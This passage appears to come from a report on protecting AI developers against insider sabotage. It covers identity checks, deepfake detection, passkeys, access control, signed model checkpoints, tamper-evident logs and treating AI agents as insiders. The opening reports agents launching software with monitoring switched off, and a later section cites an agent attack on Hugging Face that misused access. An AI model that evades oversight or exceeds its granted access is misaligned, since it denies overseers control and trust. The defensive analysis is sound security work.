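Poor detection is just as plausible. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which it said exposed a gap in its oversight. A person could exploit the same gap. A company that caught an employee might dismiss them quietly, and ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal only after rumours had spread.

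The lack of public cases makes frequent, easily detected sabotage unlikely, but it is compatible with a handful of well-hidden cases. If there had been ten cases, each with an even chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would stay hidden would be about one in a thousand. If each had only a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, it would be about 60 per cent. Developers could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many staged attempts to tamper with their oversight their own staff had caught.

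## Identity verification

A log that names an account helps an investigator only if the company knows who was using the account. The company needs more than one check to establish this, because an impostor who fails at the login page can still ask the help desk for a new password or apply for a job at the company.

NIST wrote the current US standard, SP 800-63-4, for federal agencies, but private companies may adopt it too. It deals mainly with people who use online services, so it covers some of the following stages of an employee's career in detail and others barely.

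| Step | What the company needs to establish | Impostor it can stop | Impostor it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The documents are genuine and belong to the applicant | An applicant with forged or stolen papers | A real person who fronts for someone else |
| First credential | The person who passed the check receives the key | Someone who takes over after the interview | A partner to whom the new employee hands the key |
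| Login | The user holds the right key or password | A stranger with a stolen password | Someone who takes over a session that is already open |
| Recovery | The person locked out owns the account | A caller who knows only a name and job title | A caller with the employee's personal details and a cloned voice |
| Change of role | The original identity check was strict enough for the new job | Someone who got in through a lighter check | Someone whose papers pass the stricter check too |
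| Departure | Every account, key and open session has ended | Someone using a former colleague's account | Someone with a shared password that nobody changed |

### Checking a new employee

The identity-proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi et al., 2025) defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), each requiring a stricter check than the one below it.

- **IAL1** requires one piece of evidence, such as a driving licence. It is meant to stop bulk attacks, such as automated sign-ups under invented names.
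- **IAL2** requires two pieces, or one that carries a digital signature the organisation can verify, such as a passport with a chip. The applicant can still do everything from home. This level is meant to stop basic forgeries and the use of stolen documents.
- **IAL3** requires the same evidence as IAL2, but the applicant must come to a place the organisation controls, deal with a trained agent, and leave a biometric sample such as a facial image or fingerprint.

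An AI company that hires a programmer remotely could still reach IAL3 by asking them to visit an office once. The trip is a small expense when the programmer will be able to change a model's weights.

The standard allows an automated document scanner to accept up to one forged document in ten. If an applicant showed the same forgery to ten companies whose scanners only just met that limit, the chance of getting it past at least one would be about 65 per cent, assuming the results were independent. The applicant's face would still have to match the photograph. The comparison software may wrongly match no more than one pair of strangers in 10,000, but that limit covers only accidental resemblance. The limit for deliberate tricks in front of the camera, such as wearing a mask, is just under 7 per cent.

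The standard also lets an organisation search for a new applicant's face among the people it has already enrolled. This could expose a worker who holds several jobs under different names. A person has to review any match before the organisation refuses the applicant, because the applicant may have a twin.

None of this catches a real person who lends their name and face to someone else, as some Americans have done for North Korean workers. The company has the best chance of catching the switch when it issues the first credential. At IAL3 it must hand over the credential in person, and if it does so on a later occasion, it must compare the recipient with the biometric sample it took earlier. At IAL2 it may post the credential to an address it has confirmed, where a helper could plug it into the company's laptop.

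### Forged faces on a screen

A remote applicant can forge the video as well as the documents. In what NIST calls an injection attack, the applicant feeds prepared or altered video into the connection in place of a real camera's picture. The 2025 revision of the standard added requirements that the organisation look for signs of a simulated camera and analyse the images for tampering. In a live video session, the agent must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between their face and the camera, which can disrupt a deepfake. Temoshok and colleagues concede that all types of remote proofing remain vulnerable in some way and that these measures will not stop every attack.

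Recent experiments give some idea of how well an interviewer could spot a fake face by eye. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed 524 people still photographs of faces and asked them to pick out the fakes. Untrained participants judging one picture at a time were right about 57 per cent of the time with fakes from StyleGAN2, an image generator released around 2020, and about 89 per cent with fakes from the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. For pictures made with GPT-5, two groups scored 75 and 82 per cent.

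Training helped most when it covered the flaws of one generator. This specific training raised the second group's score on GPT-5 pictures from 82 to 94 per cent, while general training barely changed the first group's score. On Stable Diffusion pictures, general training reduced accuracy from 88 to 81 per cent because participants began to reject real photographs. Recruiters seldom know which generator an impostor has used, so the results for general training are probably a better guide to how much training would help them.

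Video is closer to what an interviewer sees. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants missed 108 of 390 deepfakes, or 28 per cent, and wrongly rejected 21 per cent of real videos. They were equally confident about real and fake videos, so an interviewer's certainty is a poor reason to skip another check. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which 24 people judged whether a speaker was the person named. They were right 81 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent when the video was fake. Participants in both tests watched clips and could not ask the speaker to turn their head, so an alert interviewer might do better, though one who is thinking about the applicant's answers might do worse.

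Software does not reliably detect deepfakes. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60 per cent, and the worst scored 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss. Ordinary image compression made detection harder, which matters because video calls are also compressed. Sumsub, which hosts the test's code, sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

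Paid products may do better than the detectors in that test, but buyers should be cautious about the advertised figures. *VendorBench-100* (2026) reviews earlier evaluations and notes that commercial detectors scored well below their vendors' claims on real-world material. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several commercial tools, including one designed for identity verification, on political deepfakes that had circulated in public, with uneven results. Political clips differ from job interviews, so neither paper shows how many false applicants a given product would catch. Meeting applicants in person avoids the risk of faked video.

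### How a passkey defeats a false website

After hiring someone, the company has to recognise the same person at every login. The login volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) sets three authentication assurance levels (AALs). A password alone is enough for AAL1. AAL2 requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical device. The organisation must also offer at least one method that resists phishing (the use of a false website or message to collect login details). AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant method and a secret key that cannot be copied from the hardware that holds it. Federal agencies must already use phishing-resistant logins for staff and contractors.

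Passkeys and hardware keys resist phishing in the same way. When an employee registers one, the device creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps the private number and gives the site the public number, which can check signatures but can't produce them. At each login, the site sends a challenge, a random number it has not used before. The browser supplies the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the device signs the challenge with the private number for that address. The site then checks the signature with the public number.

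Suppose an employee follows a link to a perfect copy of the company's login page at a slightly different address. The browser reports the false address, and the device has no private number for it, so the thief gets no signature that the real site would accept, even if the employee notices nothing wrong. Replaying a recording of an earlier, genuine login would also fail, because the real site sends a different challenge each time.

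A six-digit code from a phone doesn't protect against phishing, because it isn't tied to a particular site. A thief can relay it from a fake page to the real one, as the Twitter hackers did with employees' login details. NIST therefore doesn't count any code that a user types by hand as phishing-resistant. Codes do protect fairly well against guessing. NIST allows at most 100 wrong attempts in a row before the system disables the device, which gives a guesser about one chance in 10,000 against a six-digit code.

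Cloud services also copy many passkeys to the owner's other devices. This keeps people from being locked out when they lose a phone, but someone who breaks into the cloud account might obtain the key. NIST accepts synced passkeys at AAL2 and forbids them at AAL3. A developer could reasonably let most staff use synced passkeys while giving hardware keys to anyone who can change weights, system prompts or logs.

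### Stolen sessions and willing accomplices

A user signs a challenge with the key when logging in, but not for every click after that. The site then gives the browser a temporary secret, usually in a small file called a cookie, and accepts whoever presents it as the same user. Malicious software on the employee's computer can copy the cookie, and the thief can then continue the session from elsewhere without the key.

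NIST limits the damage from a stolen session mainly by limiting how long the session lasts. At AAL3 a session must end after 12 hours, and should end after 15 minutes without activity. The shorter limit protects an unattended computer, but a thief who stays active will not trigger it and may have up to 12 hours, which is ample time to edit a system prompt. A newer method ties the session to the original device, so a copied cookie does not work on another one. The company can also require a new login when a session suddenly moves to another country or the user's typing rhythm changes.

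Neither measure helps much if the intruder controls the employee's own computer remotely, because the key, the cookie and the location are all genuine. The employee may even be helping, and NIST says that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" about users who deliberately collude with attackers. A hardware key stops an accomplice from sharing one credential with several people at once, as they could with a password, but they can still lend the key to one person. Unannounced meetings in person would make a substitution harder to sustain, especially if a colleague asked the employee to explain recent work.

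### Lost keys and deceived help desks

People lose phones and keys, so every company needs a way to let them back in. An attacker who can't defeat the key may try to have the company replace it. NIST accepts several forms of proof for recovering an AAL2 account:

- two recovery codes obtained by different methods, for example one that the employee printed out earlier and one sent to a confirmed address;
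- one recovery code together with another login method that still works;
- a repeat of the original identity check.

The company must also notify the employee of every account recovery, so that the real owner can object. A code sent by text message expires within ten minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours.

Recovery of an AAL3 account depends on how the company first verified the employee's identity. If it did so in person at IAL3, it must compare the person asking for a new key with the biometric sample it took then. If it used a lower level, the AAL2 rules apply, so a company could issue strong hardware keys and still replace them after checking only two codes. NIST also allows other methods, including a conversation with a member of staff, if the organisation analyses the risk and documents the method. Much of a help desk's security therefore depends on rules that the company writes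 itself.

Adding a new key while the old one still works carries a similar risk. The employee may have to copy a short code from one device to another, and NIST warns that an attacker could trick them into entering the attacker's code or revealing their own. *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (Sakimura, 2025) also raises the possibility that attackers could hijack accounts through this part of the standard.

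A caller's voice gives a help-desk worker only weak evidence of identity. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with clips from 138 speech-generating systems. The players recognised 71.2 per cent of fake clips, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of real clips as real, down from 72.7 per cent. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players recognised 61.3 per cent of them. The players were volunteers and could replay each clip, whereas a help-desk worker can't replay a caller's words during a call.

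Müller and Choong's own detection software was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but only about 84 per cent of the time for the two hardest families of generators. One of the two researchers also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. They trained the detector partly on private data, so another company's product might perform differently.

Software that is 94.5 per cent accurate would still raise many false alarms at a busy help desk. Suppose that it is equally accurate on real and fake voices, and that one caller in 1,001 is an impostor with a cloned voice. It would flag about 55 of the 1,000 honest callers and miss the impostor about one time in 18. Fewer than two alarms in a hundred would be genuine, so staff might start to ignore them. Human listeners with the players' error rates would wrongly suspect about 359 of the honest callers.

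People often mistake a cloned voice for the real one, even when they know the speaker. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes another in which people heard a clone of a professor they knew and judged it correctly in only 37 per cent of cases. NIST forbids voice comparison for login.

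Help desk staff can avoid judging a caller's voice by hanging up and ringing the number in the company's staff records. This stops an impostor who has only a convincing voice and some personal details. It fails if the impostor has already persuaded the phone company to redirect the employee's number, or the help desk to change the number on record. The company could require the few people who can alter a model or its records to collect a new security key in person. An engineer travelling abroad might lose a day's work, so managers should agree on the rule before anyone is locked out and asking for an exception.

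### Why the weakest route matters most

A company's overall protection depends on every route that an impostor can try. In an invented example, an impostor has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through the login page, a 5 per cent chance of deceiving the help desk and a 1 per cent chance of being hired under a false name. If the three chances are independent, the chance that at least one attempt works is

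1 − (0.999 × 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.0604, or about 6.0 per cent.

Making the company's login page perfect would lower the figure only to 5.95 per cent. Reducing the help desk's failure rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would alone lower it to about 2.1 per cent.

The three chances probably aren't fully independent, since a good set of stolen documents would help with both hiring and recovery. This hardly affects the result, because however they are related, the total must be between the largest chance, 5 per cent, and the sum of all three, 6.1 per cent.

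Repeated attempts matter far more, because ten separate tries at the help desk, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would give the impostor about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company can reduce this risk by recording failed recovery requests in one place, so that the worker who takes the tenth call knows about the other nine. These percentages are invented, and few companies know their own. A company could estimate its help desk's figure by having trusted testers telephone with false stories and counting how often the testers obtain a new key.

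### Changing jobs and leaving

Someone may join as a temporary data labeller after a quick remote check, then move to a team that trains models. The login system will treat them as a known employee, although nobody has checked their identity closely enough for the new job. The standard provides for raising a person's assurance level later, and a transfer is a sensible time to do it. An impostor who passed the lighter check would then have to appear in person or turn down the transfer. The company also has to update the account's access permissions.

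When an employee leaves, NIST expects the organisation to cancel their credentials promptly, but does not set a number of hours. Cancelling a password may not end a session that is already open. It also may not cancel access tokens, which let one program act for a user in another and can remain valid long after the user has gone. Old laptops may still hold working keys when the company sells them.

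Contractors' departures are easier to overlook, because their own employer knows when they leave and the AI developer may not. If each contractor's account expires on a set date unless a named manager renews it, a forgotten account will close by itself.

### Visitors and outside testers

Reception staff have to make a similar identity check in a few minutes, often with a queue behind the visitor. The host should book the visit in advance, giving the visitor's name, employer, purpose and the rooms they need, so that the receptionist can compare an identity document with the booking. If a repairer arrives without a booking, the receptionist should call the repair company on the number in the contract and ask whether it employs this person and whether it sent them today, since a real employee might turn up without having been sent.

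A visitor's badge should show a photograph, an expiry date and the permitted areas, so that staff can tell whether the visitor is allowed to be where they meet them. But people can lend their badges, as Linwei Ding did when a colleague at Google scanned his badge for him. Doors to server rooms could also require a PIN or a face check, which would have made that deception harder, though the badge's owner can share a PIN too.

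An escort is useful only if they stay with the visitor and understand the job. An engineer who has read the work order will probably notice if a technician opens the wrong cabinet, but a receptionist may not. The person who requests the visit should not be the only one who admits and escorts the visitor. Otherwise an insider could bring in accomplices, as happened at Sumitomo Mitsui.

Outside testers need the same treatment online. A contract with a testing company doesn't identify the people who will use the model, so the developer should approve each tester by name, check their identity and give them their own hardware key. The outsiders who reportedly used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos Preview would then also have needed the contractor's key or a session that was already logged in. For tests that involve breaking into a building or a network, the developer, the landlord and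 the guards should all have the same list of names, dates and permitted actions, along with a phone number that is answered at any hour.

### A true name and a hidden purpose

All these checks establish who someone is but can't establish what that person intends. Temoshok and colleagues exclude decisions about an applicant's suitability from the proofing standard. Employers use background checks to look for signs of divided loyalty or past dishonesty, and these rely on different evidence and are prone to different errors.

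Reliable identification can still discourage an insider, because it makes damage easier to trace to the person who caused it. That matters less to someone who expects to be abroad before anyone notices, or who believes the damage is justified. The ByteDance intern, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, and Linwei Ding all worked under their own names.

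## Access control

Limiting which jobs and code the ByteDance intern's account could use or change might have stopped him, but no identity check would have. Access control sets such limits, including what each account may do, for how long, and who else has to agree. A change to a deployed model's system prompt shows how the main controls work.

### One request to change a system prompt

Suppose an engineer wants to add a sentence telling a shop's chatbot how to answer questions about refunds. The company that runs the chatbot has 3,000 staff, half of them engineers.

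**Least privilege** determines whether she can edit the prompt at all. The lowest of the five security levels that RAND (2024) defines for AI developers requires only a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources. A company that gave editing rights to the whole engineering role would let 1,500 people change the prompt. From level 3 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a finer system that also considers her project and the condition of her laptop. She could then edit the shop chatbot's prompt from a company laptop, but not the prompt of the company's coding assistant.

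**Separation of duties** divides a task so that nobody can complete all of it alone. For example, an engineer writes a sentence for a prompt, a colleague reviews it, and a release program that neither of them can alter puts it into use. The people who keep the logs have no permission to edit prompts.

**Time-limited access** means that a person's permission to edit begins when they file a request giving a reason, and ends a few hours later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want administrators' powers to work this way, with software removing the permission automatically and recording each use. Someone who stole an administrator's password when no permission was active couldn't edit anything without filing a false request, so each request should also alert a colleague.

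**Multi-party authorisation** requires at least one other person to agree before the sentence reaches users. The reviewer has to approve the exact text the company will release. Otherwise, the engineer could get a harmless version approved and then replace it, so the system should cancel the approval whenever the text changes.

At level 3 and above, RAND calls for two people to approve changes to sensitive code. It considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether through a "force submit" button, direct access to the files, or a flaw in the approval software. At level 4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code through which staff access the weights. The delay gives several people time to see the change and block it. A company could apply the same delay to system prompts.

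These controls would have stopped the two unauthorised changes to Grok at different points. The employee who edited the prompt in February 2025 had asked nobody, so a compulsory second approval would have been enough if the reviewer had objected. In May, someone bypassed xAI's existing review process, so adding another approver would have achieved little unless the bypass was also closed. A release program that accepted only approved text would have closed it. A 24-hour delay would also have helped, because the edit took effect at about 3.15 a.m., when few colleagues were likely to be watching.

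Access control would have been less useful against the faulty update of July 2025, because two honest engineers could easily have approved it without realising that it restored old instructions. To catch the error, the release program would have had to assemble the full instructions Grok was about to receive and compare them with the approved set.

### Signed checkpoints

The same kind of comparison can protect a model's weights, although nobody can read through trillions of numbers. It uses a hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same checksum.

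A hash alone doesn't protect the file from an insider who can replace both the weights and the record of what their hash should be. The people who approve a release therefore add a digital signature, which works like the passkeys that staff use to log in. The process has three steps:

1. When testing ends, a program computes the hash of the tested checkpoint.
2. The approvers sign the hash with a private key, which they keep in a separate device.
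3. Before a server loads the model, it computes the hash again, checks the signature with the matching public key, and refuses to run the model if either check fails.

An engineer who swapped the file after testing would also need the private key. A company can split that key among several people so that none of them can sign alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list this technique, called threshold cryptography, among their measures for protecting software.

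The check takes little time. One machine processing two gigabytes a second could hash a 10-terabyte model in about 83 minutes, and 100 such machines, each handling a part, could do it in less than a minute.

A saboteur might attack the comparison program instead of the weights. At level 3, RAND recommends that the company keep a "gold image", a read-only, hashed copy of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compare the software in use with it. RAND notes that a mismatch may come from a simple mistake, but the company still needs to correct it. RAND recommends gold images mainly to prevent theft, but says a company could extend them to protect the rest of the system from tampering.

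Signing is much less useful during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no approved hash to compare them with. The training program can sign each checkpoint when saving it and check the signature when loading it. This would detect changes made to the file in storage, but not changes to the training data or code, because the program would sign the corrupted checkpoint too.

Developers can narrow this gap by signing, along with the weights, a record of the previous checkpoint's hash, the code version and the training data files used since that checkpoint. If a later test revealed a fault, investigators would know which inputs to examine. They still couldn't prove that those inputs produced the weights, because repeating a training run rarely gives identical results. A signature on the finished model therefore shows that it is the one the company tested, but doesn't show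 whether someone corrupted it earlier.

### Logs that their subjects cannot edit

The signatures and approvals leave records, which help an investigator only if the people they describe can't rewrite them. From level 2 up, RAND asks developers to store a record of every sensitive action in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits. For the refund sentence, the log should include the old and new text, the reason for the change, the accounts that wrote and approved it, and the time it went live.

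Whoever administers the storage may still be able to replace the whole log. One defence is for each entry to include the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes entry 500, entry 501 no longer matches what comes before it. A saboteur with control of the log could recompute every later entry in seconds, so another department should save a copy of the latest hash, perhaps once a day. A rewritten log won't match that copy, which is only a few dozen characters long.

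At level 4, RAND calls for hardware to protect the logs. It suggests a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction, to a separate network. Staff on the monitored side can send entries through the diode but can't change them afterward. The people who keep the log should report to someone outside the team whose work it records. Otherwise, that team's manager could order them to leave things out.

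Even a perfect log records only actions that pass through the systems that write to it. An engineer who changes the live prompt by another route may leave no entry. Comparing the live prompt with the last logged version every few minutes would reveal the change, but not who made it.

### What a second approver is worth

An invented example shows how much these controls could help. Suppose that 200 people can each change a model alone, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being malicious, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is

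1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.181, or about 18 per cent.

Cutting the group to 20 people lowers the figure to about 2 per cent. The company could instead keep all 200 and require two people for every change, an author and a reviewer. A saboteur would then need a malicious colleague. To find the chance that the group contains at least two malicious people, subtract the chance of exactly one from the previous result:

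1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − (200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹) = 0.017, or about 1.7 per cent.

The two measures give similar results here only because of the rate chosen. Nobody knows the true rate, and the comparison depends heavily on it.

| Chance that each person is malicious | 200 people, any one can act | 20 people, any one can act | 200 people, two must act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
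| 0.1% | 18% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 87% | 18% | 60% |

When malicious staff are very rare, requiring a second approver helps more than limiting access to a smaller group. When they are common, the smaller group is safer, because 200 people would probably include two saboteurs. A company can also do both. At the middle rate, a group of 20 with a two-person rule has about one chance in 5,300 of containing two malicious people.

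Two malicious people in the same group may not know about each other. If the software picks each reviewer at random from the other 199 people, a saboteur with one unknown ally has about a 0.5 per cent chance of getting that ally for any particular change. Letting authors choose their own reviewers removes this protection.

The figure of 1.7 per cent depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

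**Collusion** makes the chances dependent on each other. A saboteur can recruit a colleague, and a foreign state that has placed one person may place another. There is a 16.4 per cent chance that the group contains exactly one malicious person. If that person had a one-in-ten chance of recruiting a colleague, the total risk would roughly double, to 3.4 per cent.

Careless approval can do more damage. If honest reviewers let through three harmful changes in ten, the risk rises to 6.7 per cent even if the saboteur recruits no one. If they approve everything, the risk returns to 18 per cent. A saboteur can also split a harmful change into small ones that each look reasonable.

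**One person with two accounts** can write a change and approve it. The second account might belong to a colleague who left a laptop unlocked, or to an invented employee whom an administrator added to the system. RAND's 24-hour delay is meant to counter an attacker who controls several employees' devices and tries to propose and approve a change overnight. The delay works only if those employees check what their accounts have approved.

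Emergency overrides let one person act when a product is failing and nobody else is awake. If ten people on the night rota can each use an override, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them is malicious, which is more than half the risk that remained under the two-person rule. A safer override would let a single person restore an earlier approved prompt but not write a new one. It would have let a lone xAI engineer remove the "white genocide" instruction but not add it.

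### What the five security levels ask

RAND's report on model weights sorts defences into levels by the attackers they should withstand. The later report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues uses the same scale for research know-how. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures for weights in RAND | Measures for know-how in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
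|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Broad roles, no shared accounts, a log of who opened the weights | Confidentiality agreements that name research know-how |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware keys, logs that staff cannot edit | Sharing only with teams that need the information |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Caps on numbers, no permanent access, two approvers | Short-lived administrator rights, formal compartments |
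| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | A 24-hour review period, logs protected by hardware | Two-person access, rotation of duties, encryption between compartments |
| 5 | The top operations of the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system | Nobody in more than one of the top compartments |

A developer that meets level 2 may have good defences against outsiders and still be exposed to its own staff. RAND excludes insiders from the threats that level 2 covers, but calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 covers them, along with disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Defending against an insider who works for a capable state requires level 4 or 5.

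Level 3 caps the number of people with each type of access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent, groups of those sizes have chances of 9.5, 4.9 and 2.0 per cent of including a malicious person. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

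Both reports are mainly about theft, so a developer could meet many of their requirements without making sabotage any harder. For example, RAND suggests limiting the output of the system for the group of 100 to 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, but authorised users may upload whatever code they like. At that rate, stealing a full copy of a one-terabyte model would take centuries. The limit wouldn't stop a saboteur, who needs no output and might do the damage by uploading a few lines of code.

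Some measures against theft could help a saboteur. At level 5, RAND wants keys that nobody can recover, so that a thief can't trick the company into issuing a replacement. If someone destroys such a key, the data it protects are lost. A developer worried about sabotage would want another copy of the data, encrypted with a separate key held by different people.

The measures that also prevent tampering are mostly those that control changes. They include two approvers, the 24-hour delay, short-lived permissions, gold images, logs that staff can't edit, and having a second person present at the keyboard. Rotating duties also helps, because a replacement may notice something the usual operator had been hiding. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces the same program. Two teams can then build the program separately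 and compare the results, which would reveal code that one team had slipped in. Limits on output, phone bans and travel restrictions do much less against sabotage.

Banerjee and Aarne note that no framework comparable to RAND's sets levels of protection against tampering. Until one exists, a developer's claim to have reached RAND's level 3 gives an outsider little information about how well the developer could stop an insider from altering a model. RAND also warns that its levels are not a standard, and judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

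### AI agents that work under staff accounts

All these rules assume that a person is behind each account. Increasingly, engineers let AI agents use their accounts to carry out tasks. An agent then has the engineer's authority, including permissions unrelated to the task. If it edits a system prompt, the log shows the engineer's name.

If an agent uses an engineer's login, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the engineer made a change, told the agent to make it, or knew nothing about it. The agent might have misunderstood her, or obeyed an instruction a stranger had hidden in a web page. An engineer could blame the agent for her own sabotage, or might struggle to prove her innocence if she wasn't responsible. If several people's agents share one account, the log doesn't even show whom to ask. RAND's lowest security level already forbids staff to share accounts, and letting an agent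 use a person's login defeats the purpose of that rule.

A better arrangement gives each agent its own account, linked to the person who started it. The agent should get only the permissions that she already has and the task requires, and should lose them when the task ends. An agent assigned to correct spelling in the prompt could propose edits but not release them. The log would record the agent, the person responsible and her instructions.

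An agent should not count as the second approver of its owner's work, since the owner controls what it does. An agent that belongs to someone else is a better check, but still a weak one if it runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the change. Two copies of a model are likely to share its faults, so the chance that both fail can't be calculated as it would be for two independent people.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with wide access may reveal one team's protected work to a member of another. At level 4, they would forbid assistants that run outside the company's own machines. A saboteur could use a poorly restricted assistant to learn how a data filter works without opening the filter's code.

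### Managing agents as insiders

Organisations have decades of experience in managing people they have to trust. Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that some of this experience applies to AI. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust, and say the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They suggest describing both human and AI insiders by how deliberate the harm is, whether an outsider directs it, how well the insider hides it, when the insider turned, and how much access the insider has.

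Most known human insiders became harmful after they joined, so a check on the first day is not enough. An AI agent might likewise become harmful after a software update or after reading a malicious instruction in a document. Human insiders also tend to gather more access than their job gave them, so a company should regularly review an agent's permissions and look for any it was not originally given.

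Martin and Mercer concede some of the comparison's limits. They warn against treating machines as if they were human, and find "benign intentions", one of the usual tests of a trustworthy person, hard to apply to an AI system. They also admit that there is little evidence for many of the practices used to manage human insiders. In early 2025 they could cite only a few examples of AI insiders, mostly from experiments. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is stronger evidence that agents can misuse their access, though it happened during an evaluation with reduced safeguards.

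Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that most US government rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Yet agents that staff build on the GenAI.mil service may already handle the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing each model under hostile conditions that resemble its job, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour will lead to its losing access. For example, an agent that tried to reach a forbidden tool would lose its permissions until someone had reviewed the case.

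Describing the risk from AI models as "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people goes too far. A company can test an agent thousands of times before giving it access, and can cancel that access in seconds without an employment dispute. But the threat of prison doesn't deter an agent, and one faulty model may be running under hundreds of staff accounts at once. Cancelling a single agent's access would leave the other copies running, so a company needs to know everywhere it is using each model.

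### The cost in time, and who holds the keys

If a team makes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews use ten hours of skilled work a day. Tired reviewers read less carefully, and careless approval removes much of the protection. It makes more sense to reserve the strictest rules for changes that could do the most harm, such as edits to a system prompt or a safety filter.

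Delays can also prolong harm. The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was in use for 16 hours, and a mandatory 24-hour wait before correcting it would have kept it in use longer. Being able to restore an earlier approved version immediately avoids this, provided that such a version exists and works.

Higher levels are much more disruptive and expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to noticeably limit how people work, and levels 4 and 5 to reshape whole organisations. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong protection was expensive and was necessary against the most capable attackers, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular company.

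Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments, which keep each team from seeing the others' work, as the main defence against a planted employee, who could then reach only one area. A more fundamental objection is that compartments also concentrate power in the few people who coordinate the areas. If one of them wanted to instil a secret loyalty in an AI system, fewer colleagues would be in a position to notice.

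A smaller group may contain fewer saboteurs, but also fewer witnesses. Suppose that each honest colleague who can see a harmful change has a 2 per cent chance of recognising it. The chance that at least one recognises it is about 98 per cent with 199 colleagues and about 32 per cent with 19. The real difference could be smaller, because colleagues may all miss the same thing, but cutting the group can still make a saboteur harder to catch.

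A company can avoid most of this trade-off for a system prompt by letting many people read it but only a few change it. A leaked prompt seldom does much harm, and xAI publishes its own. Read access to weights is riskier because anyone who can read them can copy them. But a developer can still show many staff the hashes, approvals and reasons for each change without showing them the weights.

An executive could still order two subordinates to approve a change. Under RAND's level 4, the security team has what RAND calls "unreasonable" power to resist pressure from leaders, and employees are told how to alert outside bodies, such as the FBI, to suspected illegitimate access involving a senior official. But a security team with that much power could also contain a saboteur, so someone outside the team needs to approve its changes.

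## Vetting and monitoring staff

Access controls limit the damage employees can do, whatever they intend. An insider-risk programme tries to find employees who mean harm, or may come to, before they do any damage. Governments and banks have run such programmes for decades. These programmes combine background checks, computer monitoring and reports from colleagues. They are less certain than a digital signature or a two-person rule because they depend on judgements about people.

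### From the job offer to the last day

Before hiring someone, an employer usually confirms their past jobs and qualifications and looks for a criminal record. For sensitive posts it may also ask about debts, other employers and links to foreign governments, since an outsider could use any of these to pressure an employee. These checks are reliable only if the identity check has matched the records to the right person.

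A background check at hiring cannot detect what an employee does later. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, and his secret dealings with Chinese companies began in 2022. A company can repeat the check when someone moves to a more sensitive job and require staff to declare outside work every year.

Once people are hired, software looks for unusual behaviour, such as logins at odd hours or attempts to open files unrelated to their jobs. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post that draws on earlier research, recommends putting one manager in charge and sharing information between the security and personnel departments. For example, security staff might see that an engineer logged in at 2 a.m., while only the personnel department knows that he was denied a promotion the day before.

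The post also argues that reports about a colleague should mostly lead to help for that colleague. People are more willing to mention a friend's debts or drinking if doing so is likely to lead to support rather than dismissal. Help may also remove the problem that a foreign recruiter would have exploited.

When someone leaves, the company has to end all their access. If an employee is likely to resent being dismissed, the company should cut off their access at the moment it tells them, and someone else should already have examined their recent changes to code and data.

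### What came before 49 acts of sabotage

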